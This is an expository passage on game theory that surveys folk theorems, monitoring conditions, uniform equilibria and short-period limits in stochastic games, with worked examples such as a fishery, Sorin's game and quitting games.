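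These conditions are easier to meet than conditions on signals alone because players can also learn about each other's actions from the next state. Two signals are too few for two players with two actions each, but two signals and two possible next states make four combinations.

The fishery with no signals has only two combinations while the stock is plentiful, and overfishing by either fleet raises the chance of depletion to 0.5, so F2 fails. Patient fleets can still reach the best equal payoff, 2/3 each, by holding back whenever the stock is plentiful. F1 and F2 are sufficient conditions, and reaching a particular payoff may require much less.

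### State changes without signals

The L/R game has no signals at all. In state 1 only player 1 has a choice, and all that anyone learns about it is whether play stays in state 1. Let p_L and p_R be the chances of staying after L and after R. Player 1's matrix is

| | Stays | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | p_L | 1 − p_L |
| **R** | p_R | 1 − p_R |

and its determinant is p_L − p_R. It therefore has rank 2, player 1's number of actions, exactly when the two chances differ. Player 2 has a single action in state 1, so the pairwise condition requires a rank of 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which player 1's rows already provide. The same holds in state 2 with the players exchanged. F1 and F2 are therefore satisfied if p_L ≠ p_R, and the folk theorem holds as long as F* has an interior and doesn't depend on the starting state. If p_L = p_R, the only equilibrium payoff is (1, 1).

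The limit jumps when the two chances become equal. If both players always choose R, a player's adjustments after staying and after moving must differ by 1/(p_R − p_L), which is 1.25 when the chances are 0.1 and 0.9, and 50 when they are 0.49 and 0.51. The payoffs (3/2, 3/2) are possible in the limit in both cases, but the second requires much more patience. In that case, a player who chooses R loses 1 − δ today and becomes 0.02 more likely to stay. Equilibrium payoffs in this game lie between 1 and 3, so the higher chance of staying is worth at most 0.04δ, and nobody chooses R unless δ is at least 0.96.

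### Full rank with short-run players

Even the strongest rank conditions don't give a full folk theorem when some players, like the households in the tax example, stay for only one period. For such games, Hörner and colleagues assume that the long-run players have pairwise full rank at every profile in which the short-run players reply optimally. The limit set then consists of the feasible payoffs that lie between a lower and an upper bound for each long-run player.

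The upper bound can lie below the player's highest feasible payoff, as it did for the party in office. When the aim is to maximise this player's payoff, a transfer from them to someone else counts as a loss. This problem doesn't arise if all players are long-run players, because the plan that maximises player i's payoff only requires i to do what is best for i, and the players can give everyone else incentives freely.

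### The theorem with chains of states

Fudenberg and Yamamoto proved their folk theorem independently, using conditions on the signals that accompany particular changes of state. For a change from s to t, player i's matrix has a column for each signal y, with entries p(t, y | s, aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) and t held fixed. If the matrix has full rank, players who know that play moved from s to t can distinguish deviations using only the signal. Full rank also means that no single player can make this change of state impossible.

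They require that between any two states there is a chain of states such that, at every step,

- every pure profile has individual full rank for every player, and
- for each pair of players, some profile has pairwise full rank.

The chains for the two requirements may differ. For example, if a fish stock can be high, medium or low, it is enough for the signals to be informative whenever the stock moves up or down by one level. They can be uninformative when the stock stays at the same level.

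Let V* be the set of long-run payoffs that are feasible and at or above the floor. Irreducibility makes this set the same for every starting state. If V* has full dimension, the set of equilibrium payoffs from each state converges to V* as δ approaches 1. More precisely, for any convex set W that has a smooth boundary and lies in the interior of V*, there is a single threshold for δ above which every payoff in W is an equilibrium payoff from every state.

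### Playing until the state returns

The proof shows that W is return-generating, so that the players can support any payoff in W with continuation payoffs that are due the next time play is in the starting state. Take a target v on the boundary of W and let λ be the outward direction there. The players follow a Markov profile whose payoff u lies beyond v in the direction λ, and they ignore all signals until play returns. On average the return is discounted by x, the expected value of δ^T, where T is the time it takes. If each player received the fixed continuation payoff

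v − (1 − x)/x · (u − v)

on return, the total payoff would be v. This continuation payoff lies inside W, a little below v in the direction λ.

Players may still want to deviate along the way. For every state s′, Fudenberg and Yamamoto therefore pick one path from s′ back to the starting state along which the rank conditions hold. After a visit to s′, players receive bonuses or penalties for what they did there, depending on the signals, but only if play then follows exactly this path.

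In the prisoner's dilemma with stakes of 1 or 2, redrawn every period with equal chances, suppose that the signal is good, bad A or bad B with the probabilities given above, at both levels of stakes. Play starts at high stakes and everyone cooperates. From either state, the next period has high stakes with probability 1/2, so a single step can serve as the path back to high stakes. After a low-stakes period, the players make a transfer only if the next period has high stakes. A defection at low stakes has no consequences if the stakes stay low, but the players don't know in advance whether they will. A player who defects at low stakes gains 1 − δ and triggers a transfer with probability 1/2 × 0.4, so the transfer must be 5(1 − δ)/δ, or about 0.05 at δ = 0.99. At high stakes, both the gain and the transfer are twice as large.

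On a longer path, the players must carry a bonus through the states in between without creating new incentives there. Suppose a fleet is owed a bonus of 1 after a season with a low stock, the path leads through a medium stock to a high one, and the stock is now medium. It rises with probability 0.3 if the fleet holds back and 0.1 if it doesn't. Promising a fixed amount when the stock becomes high would reward the fleet for holding back, which the bonus isn't meant to do. The payment must have the same expected value whatever the fleet does.

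| | Stock rises, good signal | Stock rises, bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Overfish | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Here the players can pay 16.7 if the stock rises and the signal is bad, and nothing otherwise. This happens with probability 0.06 whatever the fleet does, so the expected payment is about 1, ignoring discounting. Individual full rank guarantees that such payments exist at every step of the path. With pairwise full rank, the players can also choose them so that their weighted sum in the direction λ is always 0.

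The argument differs when λ concerns only one player, for example when the aim is to hold player i to a low payoff. Player i then gets no bonuses and plays a best reply over the whole stretch until the state returns, while the others get bonuses that make them willing to punish i. In a repeated game, i's best reply concerns only one period and doesn't depend on δ. In a stochastic game it can change with δ, so Fudenberg and Yamamoto let i's strategy depend on δ.

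### One pair of bounds for all discount factors

Since incentives in a stochastic game cannot be rescaled from one discount factor to a higher one, Fudenberg and Yamamoto replace that step of the older proof with a property called uniform decomposability. It requires two positive numbers ε and K and a threshold for δ, the same for every payoff v in W and every direction λ. For every δ above the threshold, the players must be able to support v with continuation payoffs that lie

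- at least (1 − δ)ε below v in the direction λ, and
- within a distance of (1 − δ)K from v.

If W has a smooth boundary, all these continuation payoffs lie in W once δ is close enough to 1. In the example with changing stakes, suppose W is a disc of radius 0.2 whose outermost point in the direction (1, 1) is (1.4, 1.4). At δ = 0.999, the fixed part of the continuation payoff lies 0.00028 inside the boundary. The high-stakes transfer moves the continuation payoff sideways by 0.014, and over this distance the disc's edge curves inwards by 0.0005, so the continuation payoff falls outside the disc. At δ = 0.9999, the fixed part lies 0.000028 inside the boundary, about ten times less, but the edge curves inwards by only 0.000005 over the sideways move, a hundred times less, so the continuation payoff stays in the disc.

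A single K works because irreducibility bounds the expected wait until play returns to the starting state, so 1 − x and all the bonuses shrink in proportion to 1 − δ.

### How the two theorems compare

Every game that satisfies Fudenberg and Yamamoto's rank conditions also satisfies F1 and F2, because the matrices of Hörner and colleagues contain the same columns and more, and adding columns cannot lower the rank. The L/R game, which has no signals, satisfies F1 and F2 but not the rank conditions. The conditions differ because Fudenberg and Yamamoto's proof gives each bonus only if play follows one particular path, so the states along the way cannot serve as evidence of what the players did. Hörner and colleagues adjust continuation payoffs after every period, whichever state comes next, so they can use the change of state as evidence.

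Their theorem also holds without irreducibility if the set of feasible payoffs and the minmax payoffs don't depend on the starting state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's proof is more direct, but only the program of Hörner and colleagues gives the limit of the equilibrium payoffs when the rank conditions fail.

The theorems also differ in how much they depend on how the game is described. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring, we can treat the observed actions as the signal. The game then has only one state, so play always returns to it, and its four signals reveal the actions. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's conditions therefore hold.

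We could equally well define the state as last period's pair of actions and have no signals. But then, if a player always cooperates, the states in which that player defected never occur, so the game is no longer irreducible. The rank conditions also fail, because without signals the matrix for a given next state has only one column, which cannot distinguish two actions.

The new description doesn't change the game. The conditions of Hörner and colleagues still hold, because F1 and F2 apply to states and signals in the same way, and last period's actions don't affect what the players can achieve from now on.

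### Does better information always help?

The rank conditions separate signals that are good enough from those that aren't, but they don't rank signals that both fall short. A common way to compare two monitoring structures is to call one a garbling of the other, and so less informative, if players could reproduce its signals by adding noise to the other's. Kandori showed in 1992 that in a repeated game, better information in this sense never shrinks the set of PPE payoffs at any discount factor. Players can reproduce the effect of the noise by averaging the continuation payoffs they would have used with the worse signal.

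This reasoning fails in a stochastic game because the next state is part of the information. If players average continuation payoffs across next states, the average may not be achievable in the state that occurs. Kim's 2019 paper, *Comparison of information structures in stochastic games with imperfect public monitoring*, gives examples in which the set of equilibrium payoffs does not grow when information improves. At a fixed discount factor, a stronger condition is enough: the signal becomes more informative for each possible change of state separately.

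The 2025 version of Kim and Obara's paper shows that patience restores the ordinary comparison and even allows a broader one. They call a monitoring structure p a weighted garbling of p′ if, for every state s,

p(t, y | s, a) = Σ_{t′,y′} γ_s(t′, y′) φ_s(t, y | t′, y′) p′(t′, y′ | s, a),

where φ_s is the noise and the weights γ_s are not negative and do not depend on the actions a. With all weights equal to 1, this is an ordinary garbling. Other weights let the players disregard some outcomes and rely on others. If p is a weighted garbling of p′ and the set H under p has full dimension, then in the limit the players can sustain at least as many payoffs from every starting state under p′ as under p. This holds for any payoff functions.

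Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two versions of the public signal. In one, players see in every period whether both cooperated, but the signal is wrong with probability 0.2. In the other, they see a signal in only 10% of periods, and it is wrong with probability 0.1. Neither version is a garbling of the other. With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 2 for a lone defector, the highest equal payoff as δ approaches 1 is 0.67 with the frequent signal and 0.875 with the rare one. The punishment must be larger with the rare signal, at 12.5 times one period's payoff from cooperation compared with 1.67 times for the frequent signal. But when both players cooperate, they are punished by mistake in only 1% of periods with the rare signal, compared with 20% with the frequent one. At δ = 0.9, the players can cooperate with the frequent signal but not with the rare one, which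 needs a δ of at least 0.93.

In Kim and Obara's second example, the two possible next states are equally likely whatever the players do. One signal is correct with probability 2/3. The other is correct with probability 3/4 if the next state is 1, but only 2/3 − ε if it is 2. Under Kim's strong condition, the second signal ranks higher only if ε = 0, and under ordinary garbling it does so up to ε = 1/12. Under weighted garbling it ranks higher for any ε, because patient players can wait for periods that lead to state 1. For the same reason, monitoring that proves what the players did in one period out of a hundred is as good as perfect monitoring in the limit as players become patient. The comparison matters most where the folk theorem fails, because better signals don't help the players where it holds.

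*Public information in Markov games* (Kloosterman, 2015) studies public news about which games the players will face, rather than signals about their actions. It considers equilibria in which all players choose the same action after every history. At a fixed discount factor, and under a curvature condition on payoffs, more informative news never enlarges the set of such equilibrium payoffs and may shrink it.

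The prisoner's dilemma with changing stakes and observed actions shows how this can happen. If players know only today's stakes, they can always cooperate when δ is at least 0.571. If they also know tomorrow's stakes, always cooperating requires δ²/2 + 3δ ≥ 2, or a δ of at least 0.606. The threshold is higher because defecting is most tempting when today's stakes are high, and the future is then worth less than usual if players know that tomorrow's stakes will be low.

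## What happens when a single move can change the game for good?

The folk theorems for patient players all require that the starting state stops mattering as δ approaches 1. This fails if a move has irreversible consequences. For example, if one absorbing state gives payoffs of (1, 0) in every period and another gives (0, 2), no payoff is possible from both, however patient the players are. The set H of payoffs possible from every starting state is then empty. Renault and Ziliotto's *Limit equilibrium payoffs in Stochastic Games* gives examples of irreversible moves, such as investing, extracting an exhaustible resource or deciding when to stop.

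### Sorin's game

In *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game*, Sorin (1986) studied a game in which player 1 can end the interaction. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 forever | 0, 2 forever |
| **Bottom** | 1 for player 2 only (0, 1), then play again | 1 for player 1 only (1, 0), then play again |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by playing Left and Right with equal probability in every period, because Top and Bottom are then both worth 1/2 to player 1. Player 2 can guarantee 2/3 by playing Left with probability 2/3, since Top is then worth 1/3 × 2 to player 2 and each period of Bottom is worth 2/3 × 1. The payoff floors for players 1 and 2 are 1/2 and 2/3 at every discount factor.

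The feasible payoffs form the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). The part at or above the floors is a smaller triangle with corners (1/2, 2/3), (1/2, 1) and (2/3, 2/3). This triangle has an interior, so if the folk theorem held, patient players could reach every payoff inside it. But for every δ, the only equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 2/3).

To see why, let w be the most that player 2 gets in any equilibrium. Take an equilibrium that yields w, and let s be the probability that player 1 plays Top in its first period. Both players must randomise in that period:

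- If Top were certain, player 2 would play Right and player 1 would get 0, which is below the floor.
- If Left were certain, player 1 would play Top for certain.
- If Bottom were certain, player 2 would sometimes play Right (because Left cannot be certain), which pays 0 today and at most w from tomorrow on. That is worth at most δw, less than w.
- If Right were certain, player 1 would play Bottom for certain.

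So Left and Right must both be worth w to player 2. After Bottom, play continues with another equilibrium, which gives player 2 at most w. Hence

w ≤ (1 − s)[(1 − δ) + δw] from Left, and
w ≤ 2s + (1 − s)δw from Right.

Raising s lowers the first bound and raises the second, so w can be largest where the two are equal. They are equal at s = (1 − δ)/(3 − δ), where both give w ≤ 2/3. Player 2 also gets at least 2/3 in any equilibrium, so every equilibrium gives player 2 exactly 2/3.

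A similar argument works for player 1. Let u be player 1's highest equilibrium payoff. Player 1's expected payoff from Top equals the probability that player 2 plays Left, so that probability must be u. Bottom gives a payoff of 1 today only if player 2 plays Right, so it is worth at most (1 − u)(1 − δ) + δu. Player 1 randomises, so u can't exceed this bound, which gives u ≤ 1/2.

The players can get (1/2, 2/3) with Markov strategies. Player 2 tosses a fair coin, and player 1 plays Top with probability (1 − δ)/(3 − δ), which is 0.048 at δ = 0.9 and 0.005 at δ = 0.99. When the players are more patient, player 1 tends to wait longer before playing Top, but neither player's payoff changes. Sorin also proved that (1/2, 2/3) is the only equilibrium payoff if the game lasts a known number of periods and the players care about their average payoff.

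### Two meanings of patience

A uniform ε-equilibrium is a single strategy profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, at any sufficiently high discount factor δ or in any sufficiently long finite game. It is an alternative to taking the limit of equilibria as δ approaches 1. A payoff is a uniform equilibrium payoff if, for every ε > 0, some uniform ε-equilibrium gives the players payoffs within ε of it.

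In repeated games with perfect monitoring, this makes no difference to the limit. Renault and Ziliotto note that the uniform equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones, and that the Nash equilibrium payoffs at δ also converge to this set. In Sorin's game, the uniform equilibrium payoffs are

(a, 2(1 − a)) with 1/2 ≤ a ≤ 2/3,

the segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). The discounted equilibrium payoff (1/2, 2/3) is not on it. At every point of the segment at least one player gets more than in the discounted equilibrium, and neither gets less.

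The payoffs must lie on this segment because play has to end. While player 1 keeps choosing Bottom, the players' payoffs add up to 1 per period, but their floors add up to 7/6. If play had a real chance of never ending, one player would eventually do better by deviating. So player 1 must choose Top sooner or later, and the payoffs are an average of (1, 0) and (0, 2).

To reach (0.6, 0.8), player 2 plays Left with probability 0.6 in every period. Player 1 plays Top with a small probability, which falls if player 2 has played Right more than 40% of the time and rises if player 2 has played Left more than 60% of the time. When player 1 plays Top, player 2 plays Left with probability 0.6, so player 1's expected payoff is 0.6 and player 2's is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If player 2 plays Right more often, hoping for the payoff of 2, Top may become so rare that play never ends, and player 2 then averages no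 more than about 0.6. If player 2 plays Left more often, play is more likely to end with Top and Left, which gives player 2 a payoff of 0.

These strategies are never an exact equilibrium of the discounted game. Player 1 gets 0.6 from Top but expects only 0.4 from a period of Bottom, so each period of waiting lowers player 1's payoff by 0.2(1 − δ). A player who cares about every gain, however small, would play Top immediately, and player 2 would respond with Right. At δ = 0.99999, a delay of 1,000 periods lowers player 1's payoff by only about 0.002. A uniform ε-equilibrium allows losses this small, so the players can reach the better payoffs, which they can't do in an exact equilibrium.

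Player 1 needs memory for this, even just to secure the floor of 1/2. From player 1's side, Sorin's game is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. Suppose player 1 plays Top with the same positive probability in every period. If player 2 always plays Right, Top eventually meets Right and player 1 gets 0 forever. If player 1 never plays Top, player 2 can always play Left, and player 1 again gets 0. Blackwell and Ferguson found in 1968 that player 1 can get as close as desired to 1/2 by reacting to the record. In Sorin's version, player 1 plays Top with probability

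1/(M + (R − L)/2)²,

where R and L count player 2's past choices of Right and Left, and M is a large number. With M = 10, the probability starts at 1/100. It falls to 1/400 when Right is 20 ahead, and rises to 1/25 when Left is 10 ahead.

Taking the limit of the discounted equilibrium strategies doesn't help. As δ approaches 1, player 1's probability of Top goes to 0, so in the limit player 1 always plays Bottom and player 2 tosses a coin. The resulting payoffs are (1/2, 1/2), which is below player 2's floor. *Acceptable Strategy Profiles in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2018) makes the same point with a similar game and proposes a more modest goal. In every finite stochastic game, for any ε > 0, there are simple strategies that give every player at least the floor minus ε at all sufficiently high discount factors. Each player's strategy needs at most |S| × n memory states, where |S| is the number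 of states in the game and n the number of players. The strategies need not be an equilibrium, so a player may gain by deviating.

### Floors after every move

When the floors depend on the state, a payoff above the floor at the start may still be out of reach, because play can lead to a state where a player can demand more. For example, in the game of keeping and sending, player 1 controls state 1, where keeping pays (1, 0), and player 2 controls state 2, where keeping pays (3, 1). Suppose very patient players start in state 1 and want (1.5, 0.25), the average with weight 3/4 on (1, 0) and 1/4 on (3, 1).

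Spending a quarter of the time in state 2 and the rest in state 1 isn't an equilibrium, because once play is in state 2, player 2 can stay there and earn 1 in every period instead of the promised 0.25. Instead, the players can toss a public coin at the start. With probability 1/4, player 1 sends play to state 2 and they stay there forever, and otherwise they stay in state 1 forever. Both outcomes are equilibria, and nobody's payoff falls below the floor of the state that play is in. As the players become very patient, their expected payoffs approach (1.5, 0.25).

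*A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) follows Dutta in calling payoffs ex post individually rational if the players can reach them without any continuation payoff falling below the current floor. Equilibrium payoffs must meet this condition, but meeting it isn't sufficient. In Sorin's game, the players could reach (0.6, 0.8) in the first period if player 1 played Top and player 2 played Left with probability 0.6. The payoffs would then be final, so they couldn't violate any later floor. Yet no discounted equilibrium gives these payoffs, because player 2 would rather play Right.

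### A set that never settles

In Sorin's game, the discounted equilibrium payoff is the same for every δ. Renault and Ziliotto ask whether, in general, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches a limit as δ approaches 1. They found that the set of Markov equilibrium payoffs always does. Like the minmax payoffs, these payoffs solve a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities, so they can't keep oscillating. We can therefore always pick one equilibrium payoff for each δ so that the chosen payoffs converge.

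The full set of equilibrium payoffs need not converge. In their example, players see all actions but have no public coin.

1. In the first state, player 1 either ends the game, which pays (1/2, 0) in every period, or passes. Passing pays (1/2, 1/2) for one period.
2. If player 1 passes, player 2 faces a similar choice. Ending the game pays (0, 1/2) forever after this period, and passing leads to a third state. Either way the current period pays (1/2, 1/2).
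3. In the third state, the players choose simultaneously:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0, then play again | −1, −1 forever |
| **B** | −1, −1 forever | 0, 1 forever |

Player 1 can get 1/2 by ending the game immediately, and player 2 can get 1/2 by ending it in the second state. If play reaches the third state, each player must therefore expect at least 1/2 from there on. The payoffs add up to at most 1 in every period, so each player must get exactly 1/2.

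There is only one way to do this. The players choose T and L for some number N of periods, which pays player 1, and then switch to B and R, which pays player 2 from then on. They must agree on the date in advance, because any mismatch costs them both. Player 1's payoff is 1 − δᴺ and player 2's is δᴺ, so the split is equal only if

δᴺ = 1/2 for some whole number N.

This holds for the discount factors δ = 0.5, 0.707, 0.794, 0.841 and so on, an infinite sequence that approaches 1. At each one, passing is part of an equilibrium with payoff (1/2, 1/2). Player 1 can also lower player 2's payoff to any level between 0 and 1/2 by ending the game in the first state with some probability. At every other discount factor, one of the players would get less than 1/2 in the third state, so player 1 ends the game at once and the only equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 0).

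The two cases can occur at nearly the same δ. At δ = 0.99, switching after 69 periods gives player 2 a payoff of 0.49984, 0.00016 too little, and switching after 68 gives player 1 too little. At δ = 0.990005, switching after 69 periods works. The set therefore keeps alternating between a point and a segment as δ approaches 1. The same happens in long finite games, where an equal split is possible only if the number of periods is even.

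The oscillation disappears if the players ignore small losses or can see a public coin toss. If a fair coin tossed when they reach the third state decides whether they play T and L forever or B and R forever, each of them gets 1/2 at every δ. No single plan suits all high discount factors, because a fixed N gives player 2 nearly everything when the players are patient enough. The only uniform equilibrium payoff is therefore (1/2, 0).

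The example may depend on payoffs that add up to exactly 1, so Renault and Ziliotto give another that survives small changes in the payoffs. Player 1 can either take (1, 1) forever from the start, or wait for N periods at a low payoff and then get 3 forever, with nothing for player 2. If the payoff while waiting is 0, player 1 is indifferent when the discount factor δ satisfies 3δᴺ = 1. At these discount factors, player 1 can randomise between the two plans, which gives player 2 a range of payoffs. At all others, at most one equilibrium gives player 2 a payoff between 1/2 and 3/4. Changing the payoffs slightly only moves the special discount factors. In this example, a coin toss before the game starts stops the oscillation, because the coin can determine the plan and player 1 no longer has to be indifferent.

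In both examples, the set of equilibrium payoffs has no interior at any discount factor. Renault and Ziliotto leave open whether the set must converge when it does have an interior. Their *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2018) shows that even sets with an interior can fail to converge when players see only a noisy signal of the state.

### Choices that bind only until the next turn

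Games in which players take turns are not irreducible, but no choice in them is permanent. Suppose the players of the prisoner's dilemma move alternately, and each cooperates unless somebody has defected since the start, in which case both defect from then on. If the second player's standing choice is Defect when play starts, the first player gets −1 in that period by cooperating and 1 in every later period, for an average discounted payoff of 2δ − 1. The second player gets 2 and then 1 forever, for an average of 2 − δ. At δ = 0.99 these payoffs are 0.98 and 1.01, compared with 1 each if the standing choice is Cooperate. The starting state affects only one period, so its influence vanishes as δ approaches 1. The players need δ ≥ 1/2 to sustain cooperation, the same as when they move simultaneously.

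In 2001 Kiho Yoon proved a folk theorem for games in which only some of the players can move in each period, and chance or past choices determine which. The theorem requires that every player get a turn within a bounded number of periods and that no two players have equivalent payoffs.

Without the condition on payoffs, taking turns can leave only one outcome, as in the coordination game where two patient players must end up at A. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) extends this result to any finite number of players and to random as well as fixed orders of moves.

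Suppose five players take turns in a fixed order. Everyone earns 2 if all choose A, 1 if all choose B and 0 otherwise, and all start at B. If the first mover switches to A, each later player has the same reason to follow, because everyone earns the same. The fifth player completes the switch four periods after the first move, and from then on everyone earns 2. The first mover can therefore count on at least 2δ⁴, which is more than the 1 from staying at B if δ is above 0.84.

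### Do uniform equilibria always exist?

The existence of Markov equilibria at every δ below 1 doesn't prove that uniform equilibria exist. In Sorin's game, the limit of the discounted equilibrium payoffs is not a uniform equilibrium payoff.

Mertens and Neyman (1981) proved that an equilibrium payoff exists in finite stochastic games between two players with opposed interests. Vrieze and Thuijsman (1989) proved existence for two players with any payoffs in absorbing games, where all states but one are absorbing, as in Sorin's game. Vieille (2000) extended this to all finite two-player games in two papers. *Two-Player Stochastic Games I* reduces the problem to a class of recursive games, in which players earn nothing until play reaches an absorbing state, and *Two-Player Stochastic Games II* proves existence for that class.

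With three players, strategies may have to be more complicated. For example, in a 1997 game by Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, any player can end the game in any period by quitting, and everyone earns 0 until someone does.

| Who quits | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 from then on |
|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 1, 3, 0 |
| Player 2 alone | 0, 1, 3 |
| Player 3 alone | 3, 0, 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
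| Players 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 |

Without discounting, there is no equilibrium in which each player's probability of quitting stays the same from period to period. For example, if nobody ever quits, any player can gain by quitting. If only player 1 quits, player 3 gets 0 but could get 1 by quitting.

The players can instead take turns, each quitting with probability 1/2 on their turn. On player 1's turn, players 1, 2 and 3 expect payoffs of 1, 2 and 1. Player 1 gets 1 by quitting. Waiting is also worth 1, because player 2 quits next with probability 1/2, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0, and otherwise play reaches player 3's turn, when player 1 expects 2. Quitting out of turn would give player 2 only 1/2 on average and player 3 the same 1 as before, so neither gains by it. Play ends after two periods on average, so discounting hardly matters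 to patient players, and these strategies are nearly an equilibrium at every high δ.

Solan proved in 1999 that every absorbing game with three players has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Whether this holds for four players was still unknown in 2020, according to *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games* (2020). The general question for stochastic games with three or more players is still open in late 2026, and *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* calls it "foundational". Irreducible games are among the solved cases and have uniform equilibria in Markov strategies.

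Much of the difficulty is in coordinating the players. Quitting games with any number of players have approximate sunspot equilibria, in which the players see a new public random number in every period. These numbers determine whose turn it is to quit and with what probability. Solan and Vieille showed in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has an approximate equilibrium if a mediator sends each player private recommendations in every period.

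Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, found that the players can sometimes do without these devices. In a stopping game, the payoffs depend on who stops first and when, and the players learn new information over time. If this information always contains enough randomness, as when everyone sees a fair coin toss in every period, the players can use it in place of an outside signal, and an ε-equilibrium exists for any number of players. With three players, one exists even without this randomness, because they can follow a repeating schedule like the one above. Whether one always exists for more than three players without it is an open question. The problem is easy with a finite horizon, since the players can reason backwards from the end.

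*The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues, 2026) adapts the recursive method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti to games without discounting and uses it to describe part of the set of approximate equilibrium payoffs in quitting games.

Whether a uniform equilibrium exists also matters for players who don't know the discount factors exactly. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* considers all preferences that never give a later period's payoff more weight than an earlier one's. If a finite game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, then for any ε > 0 a finite list of strategy profiles covers all these preferences. Each profile is an ε-equilibrium for a range of preferences, and its payoffs hardly vary within that range.

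## What if players move often but the state changes rarely?

An irreversible move can make the starting state matter however patient the players are. The starting state also matters when the state can change back but rarely does. For example, firms may reset their prices every day while their technology changes once in several years. Their daily discount factor is very close to 1, but they still heavily discount what happens after the next breakthrough. The folk theorems for patient players therefore don't describe such firms.

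### Two routes to a discount factor near 1

If players discount at a constant rate r and each period has length Δ, their discount factor for one period is δ = e^(−rΔ). It approaches 1 as players become more patient or as periods get shorter. In a repeated game with perfect monitoring, the two changes are equivalent because only the product rΔ matters. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that when monitoring is imperfect, a lower discount rate always makes more cooperation possible, but shorter periods make less possible if the discount rate is already low.

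In a stochastic game, the two ways of raising δ differ even without noisy signals, because a shorter period also leaves less time for the state to change. In the fishery, suppose both fleets hold back whenever the stock is plentiful. A plentiful stock then becomes depleted with probability 0.1 per season, and a depleted stock recovers with probability 0.2. Suppose δ rises from 0.95 to 0.995 in each of the two ways.

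| | Payoff from a plentiful stock | Payoff from a depleted stock |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| δ = 0.995, same chances per period | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| δ = 0.995, periods and chances a tenth as large | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Both payoffs approach 2/3 if δ approaches 1 because players become more patient. If it does so because periods become shorter, the payoffs approach 5/7 with a plentiful initial stock and 4/7 otherwise, so starting with a plentiful stock remains an advantage in the limit.

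The order of the limits often doesn't matter. Sorin and Vigeral (2015), in *Operator approach to values of stochastic games with varying stage duration*, studied games between two players with opposed interests. At a fixed discount rate, the value of the game converges as the periods get shorter. As the players become very patient, the value approaches the same limit for every period length.

Games with short periods approximate games in continuous time, which are easier to calculate with but harder to define, because players can react instantly. Neyman (2013), in *Stochastic Games with Short-Stage Duration*, avoids this difficulty by studying games with discrete periods that shrink toward 0. He proved that for any fixed discount rate, one Markov profile can be used for all short periods, and the most a player can gain by deviating from it goes to 0 as the periods shrink. He also proved that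 uniform equilibrium payoffs exist in this limit for any number of players, if payoffs and the probability of a state change are proportional to the length of the period. Nobody has yet proved that they exist for any number of players when the period length is fixed.

### One state at a time

Pęski and Wiseman describe all PPE payoffs as the periods shrink. In their model, play moves from state s to another state t with probability

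(1 − δ) γ(t | s, a)

per period, where γ(t | s, a) is the rate at which this change happens, divided by the rate at which the players discount. Write γ(s, a) for the sum over all t. If γ(s, a) = 1, about half of a player's discounted payoff comes from the time before the first change. In general the share is about 1/(1 + γ(s, a)). In the fishery γ is 2 while both fleets hold back, 10 if one overfishes and 18 if both do, and the stock recovers at a rate of 4.

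Suppose the players repeat the profile a until the state changes, and then receive the continuation payoff u_t if the new state is t. Their payoff v satisfies

v = (1 − δ) r(s, a) + δ(1 − δ) Σₜ γ(t | s, a) u_t + δ[1 − (1 − δ) γ(s, a)] v.

Solving for v, the factor 1 − δ cancels, and the result is what Pęski and Wiseman call the pseudo-instantaneous payoff:

ψ(s, a, u) = [r(s, a) + δ Σₜ γ(t | s, a) u_t] / [1 + δγ(s, a)].

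The formula combines an action's current payoff with its effect on the next state. These are of the same order of magnitude, because one period's payoff and the chance that the state changes in that period both shrink in proportion to 1 − δ. The formula still makes sense at δ = 1, which here describes players who discount the future as before but can change their actions at any moment.

As long as the state lasts, the players are in effect repeating a one-period game with the payoffs ψ. In the fishery at δ = 1, if the payoff once the stock is depleted is 4/7, each fleet gets 0.71 when both hold back and 0.54 when both overfish. If only one overfishes, it gets 0.70 and the other gets 0.43. So if one fleet holds back, the other does best to hold back too.

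### Upper and lower bounds

In a stochastic game, unlike a repeated game, the feasible payoffs and the floor in one state depend on what the players can expect in the other states, so Pęski and Wiseman define them for all states together. Let F assign a set of payoffs F(s) to each state s.

- F is self-feasible if every payoff in F(s) is a weighted average of payoffs ψ(s, a, u) in which each u_t belongs to F(t).
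- F is self-individually rational if every payoff in F(s) gives each player i at least

e_i(s; F) = min over the others' actions and over u from F of [max over i's actions of ψᵢ(s, a, u)].

The second condition lets the other players threaten player i with the worst continuation payoffs in F after the state changes. Let V be the largest collection that meets both conditions. One can compute V by starting from sets that are too large and iterating, as with the operator B.

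In the limit, every PPE payoff from s lies in V(s), because play after a change of state is again an equilibrium and so the sets of equilibrium payoffs satisfy both conditions at each δ.

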